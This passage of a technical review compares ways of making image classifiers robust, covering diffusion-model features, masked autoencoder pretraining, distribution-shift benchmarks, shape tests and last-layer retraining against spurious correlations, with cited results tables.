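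Huang and colleagues tested how much robustness a diffusion model provides by itself. They trained a linear classifier on the internal features of a frozen diffusion model and fixed the noise so that randomness could not make attacks look weaker than they were. The classifier withstood small changes to the input better than an ordinary network, but it still needed adversarial training to be competitive. The diffusion features relied less on fine detail than an ordinary network's, which fits the account of how noise hides texture.

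So far, diffusion models have contributed most to adversarial robustness when used to help train discriminative networks. The strongest current method generates a large number of extra images with a diffusion model and trains a discriminative network on them adversarially. Huang and colleagues used between one million and 50 million generated images in their CIFAR-10 experiments. They also added a loss that pulls the network's features towards those of the diffusion model, and they report higher accuracy both on ordinary images and under attack. The resulting classifier needs no diffusion model at test time.

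## Generative pretraining followed by an ordinary classifier

A generative model can help a classifier without scoring any classes, as in the alignment loss of Huang and colleagues. Generative pretraining is a more common way to do this. A network first learns to reconstruct or generate images without labels. Its internal activations, called features, are then fed to an ordinary classification head. A linear head multiplies an image's features h(x) by one weight vector per class to get the logits, and a softmax converts these to p(y|x). The final decision is therefore discriminative, and it takes one pass through the network however many classes there are.

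A linear probe freezes the network and trains only the classifier's weight vectors, so it measures how well a weighted sum of the features can predict the labels. Full fine-tuning trains the whole network on the labels, so pretraining provides only the initial weights.

Pretraining without labels can't teach a network to associate water with the class "water bird", because it involves no classes. But the network does learn to represent water, which fills much of the picture, so it can still learn the shortcut once it is trained with labels.

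### Masked autoencoders

He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, proposed the best-known form of generative pretraining for images. It works as follows:

1. Cut a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 square patches.
2. Remove 75% of the patches at random, which leaves 49.
3. Run the encoder, a vision transformer, on those 49 patches only.
4. Put a learned placeholder at each missing position and pass the full set to a small decoder.
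5. Train both networks to reduce the squared error between the decoder's predictions and the missing pixels.
6. Discard the decoder and use the encoder on whole pictures.

The mask has to be large because a network can fill in a few missing patches by extending nearby lines and textures. BERT, by comparison, typically hides 15% of the words in a text. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 54.6% to 73.5% as the masked share increased to 75%. Fine-tuned accuracy depended much less on the masked share.

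The decoder can also predict tokens instead of pixels, as the earlier method BEiT does. With a large transformer (ViT-L), predicting tokens gave 85.3% accuracy after fine-tuning and 71.6% with a linear probe. Predicting pixels, rescaled within each patch, gave 85.4% and 73.9%, without a tokenizer trained on 250 million other images. Accuracy fell slightly when the decoder predicted only the main components of each patch, so fine detail seems to be useful in pretraining. A masked autoencoder may therefore rely on fine texture more than a diffusion model, whose training hides texture under noise.

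### Why probes and fine-tuning disagree

He and colleagues compared their masked autoencoder with MoCo v3, a contrastive method that trains a network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture and different features to different pictures. MoCo v3 was more accurate with a linear probe (77.6% against 75.8%) but less accurate after fine-tuning (84.1% against 85.9%). Fine-tuning only the last of the masked autoencoder's 24 transformer blocks raised its accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%. The features contained most of the information that the linear probe had missed, but in a form that a linear layer couldn't use.

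*Evolved Hierarchical Masking for Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) also found linear-probe accuracy and fine-tuned accuracy somewhat uncorrelated. *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (2026) added a loss term that spreads the features more evenly, which improved linear-probe accuracy without hurting fine-tuned accuracy. Poor linear-probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network has failed to learn something.

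Pixel prediction is still competitive. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) presents Pixio, an updated masked autoencoder trained on 2 billion web images, and reports that it performs comparably to or better than DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. These are the developers' own results, and features that are good in general may not be robust to a particular distribution shift.

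### Shifted versions of ImageNet

He and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned models on shifted images and compared them with transformers of the same sizes trained on labels from the start. Both kinds of model were trained only on ImageNet-1K. Each cell gives the masked autoencoder's result first and the supervised network's second. The ImageNet-C column gives an error score, so lower is better.

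| Size | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 83.6% / 82.3% | 51.7 / 45.8 | 48.3% / 49.4% | 34.5% / 35.6% | 35.9% / 27.2% |
| Large | 85.9% / 82.6% | 41.8 / 42.3 | 59.9% / 50.9% | 45.3% / 37.5% | 57.1% / 29.6% |
| Huge | 86.9% / 83.1% | 33.8 / 41.3 | 64.4% / 50.3% | 49.6% / 38.0% | 68.2% / 33.1% |

At the base size, masked pretraining helped only on ImageNet-A, but at the huge size it helped everywhere by a wide margin. Higher accuracy on ordinary photographs explains only a small part of the huge model's gains on the other tests. It gained 3.8 points on ordinary photographs, 14 on renditions and 12 on sketches. On the line through the five ResNets used earlier, a 3.8-point gain on ordinary photographs would come with gains of about 3 points on renditions and 4 on sketches. That line is only a rough guide because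 the ResNets were all less accurate than these networks.

The supervised networks hardly improved with size, and the two larger ones tended to overfit. Masked pretraining gives the network a new prediction task at every pass, which probably lets a large network learn from 1.28 million images without memorising them. If so, the benefit comes from regularisation rather than from anything specific to modelling p(x).

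Combining these figures with those from *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* gives a rough comparison with generative classifiers. All the models below are large and learned only from ImageNet-1K:

| Classifier | What the labels train | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder, He and colleagues | Whole network | 85.9% | 59.9% | 57.1% |
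| Supervised ViT, He and colleagues | Whole network | 82.6% | 50.9% | 29.6% |
| Supervised ViT, Sudakov and colleagues | Whole network | 80.3% | 40.9% | 16.6% |
| DINOv2, Sudakov and colleagues | Linear head | 81.9% | 47.6% | 36.3% |
| RandAR, 20 orders, Sudakov and colleagues | Whole network, as a class input | 78.0% | 46.3% | 14.5% |

The masked autoencoder has the highest accuracy in every column. But the two supervised ViTs are 10 points apart on renditions, so differences in training recipe, image size or scoring could account for much of its 13.6-point lead over RandAR there. Its lead on sketches is only 4.7 points (45.3% against 40.6%). On ImageNet-A, the gap of more than 40 points is too large for such differences to explain. A generative classifier is therefore not the obvious choice for these shifts, even when the only training data are ImageNet photographs.

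The training recipe also matters within a single family of models. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which studies contrastive image-text training, reports that one change raised accuracy on ordinary photographs by 0.5 points and the average over six test sets by 1.4. Fine-tuning can reduce robustness. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) describes this for CLIP, where averaging the original and fine-tuned weights recovers much of the lost robustness. This remedy doesn't work for a masked autoencoder, because it needs a model that can already classify before fine-tuning.

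Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, tested a fine-tuned base-size masked autoencoder on ten ImageNet classes with 50 pictures each. Accuracy was 89.8% under the mildest blur, 80.8% under the strongest, and 60.8% after they hid the 90% of patches that the network attended to most. The model performed poorly on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. These figures don't show that masked pretraining caused the robustness, because they didn't test a supervised network on the same pictures, and in He and colleagues' test the base-size masked autoencoder handled corruptions worse than its supervised counterpart.

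### Tests of shape

Doubts about the cue-conflict test also apply to studies of pretraining. Kim and colleagues expected contrastive pretraining to increase models' use of shape. They found no significant change with the standard test (p = 0.684) but a significant change with their balanced test (p = 0.009).

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, test shape processing without setting shape against texture. They generate pairs of pictures from the same 16 patches, arranged differently to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network scores only if it recognises both, so it has to use the arrangement. With nine classes, guessing gets both right about 1% of the time.

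Across 86 networks, the highest scores came from DINOv2 and from models trained to match pictures with text. An ordinary supervised ViT-B/16 scored 23.6% and a ViT-B/16 trained with text scored 77.8%, although their ImageNet accuracies were within 1.5 points. Masked autoencoders were also tested but were not among the top families. Models can therefore learn overall shape well without reconstructing pictures, and reconstruction doesn't appear to be the best way to learn it.

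### Features from inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model can also supply features for a classifier. One adds a chosen amount of noise to an image, runs the denoising network once, and reads the activations at a chosen layer. According to Huang and colleagues, the best features usually come from near the middle of the network and from a low noise level, which removes irrelevant detail but keeps the object.

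Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, froze diffusion models trained without labels and put a small head on the features, either a linear layer or a single attention layer. They measured robustness to adversarial attacks only. On CIFAR-10, with an attention head on the eighth block, the noise level set the balance between the two kinds of accuracy:

| Noise step | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under a 20-step attack |
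|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 2% |
| 30 | 85% | 25% |
| 90 | 73% | 39% |

On ImageNet, a linear head reached 61.9% accuracy on ordinary images and 46.3% under a 10-step attack. A standard ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 reached 97.9% on ordinary images and 0% under AutoAttack, while the diffusion head at step 90 reached 56%.

That 56% is suspicious because the same head got only 44% under APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack. A picture survives AutoAttack only if it survives every attack in the set, so the accuracy should not be higher than 44%. A likely cause is that the head draws fresh noise each time it classifies a picture. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on a similar head with an attack that averages over the noise, and accuracy fell from 46.0% to 17.3%. They also found, with fixed noise, that the features resist small attacks, but the headline figures overstate how much.

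Huang and colleagues instead bring the features into adversarial training through their alignment loss. With x̂ as the attacked picture, the full loss is

L = L_adv − λ · sim(g(h(x̂)), h_diff(x_t))

Here L_adv is the usual adversarial training loss, h gives the classifier's features and h_diff those of a frozen diffusion model for a noisy copy x_t of the picture. The small network g converts one feature space into the other, sim is cosine similarity, and λ sets the strength. Training with a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet gave these results:

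| Starting point | Diffusion features in the loss | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No | 70.7% | 48.1% |
| Random weights | Yes | 73.8% | 50.2% |
| DINOv3 | No | 74.7% | 54.9% |
| DINOv3 | Yes | 76.9% | 55.5% |

The diffusion features helped in both cases, but starting from DINOv3 raised accuracy under attack by 6.8 points, about three times the gain from diffusion features when starting from random weights. DINOv3 was not trained to generate images, and its training set was far larger. Contrastive pretraining may also give some protection. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that MoCo v3, a contrastive method, consistently lost less accuracy under attack than other methods, both with a linear probe and on ImageNet itself.

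Huang and colleagues also ran a control for whether noise alone explains what diffusion models learn. They trained the same encoder to predict the class from the same noisy pictures, then used its features in place of the diffusion features. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 62.6% with these features, 63.4% without any such features and 64.1% with the diffusion features. Noise alone was not enough here, although the differences are small. When they used features from a masked autoencoder, DINOv3 or CLIP as the target, training collapsed at every strength they tried. Reconstruction without noise therefore didn't work either, but a collapsed run is weak evidence about the quality of the features.

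### Whether the head brings the shortcut back

Neither of these diffusion studies tested a spurious correlation. The best evidence on how a head treats one comes from retraining the last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50s, already pretrained on ImageNet, on versions of Waterbirds. They then tested them on the usual pictures and on birds against plain grey:

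| Training birds on the matching background | Worst group, usual pictures | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any images of birds on the wrong background could recognise the birds once the background was removed. It had learned the core feature but gave the background too much weight.

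Their method, DFR (deep feature reweighting), refits only the last layer, by logistic regression on a small held-out set with balanced groups. It needs group labels only for that set. Any rise in worst-group accuracy must come from information already in the features. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 92.3% for DFR and 91.6% for Group DRO, the worst-group training of Sagawa and colleagues.

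Pretraining supplies most of these features. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports 88.2% on Waterbirds for an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with only its last layer refitted to that dataset. Waterbirds is therefore a weak test of what a pretrained network learns from biased data.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and an object that was harder to classify in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, the networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group. A new last layer could still recover the harder feature when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but did much less well when it showed a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label 99% or 95% of the time, the new layer did almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone. So gradient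 starvation may often leave a core feature in the network but with too little weight, and may prevent the network from learning the feature only in extreme cases.

A head trained on biased labels can bring a shortcut back for the same reason that an exact classifier classifies the cow on sand as a camel. It relies on the background when the background predicts the label more reliably than the core feature does. Good features therefore protect against a shortcut only if the head can decode the core feature reliably enough. This could be a particular problem for linear heads on masked autoencoders, whose features are harder to decode linearly.

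How the head is trained also matters. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) used frozen features from three networks, including DINOv2, to classify Waterbirds. Linear heads trained by gradient descent could reach very different solutions, some with much better worst-group accuracy than others.

These retraining studies included no networks that learned by reconstructing or generating pictures, so they can't show whether generative pretraining makes the core feature easier for a head to use. The closest evidence is from text, where adding p(x) to the objective did not improve worst-group accuracy in Li and colleagues' test on CivilComments.
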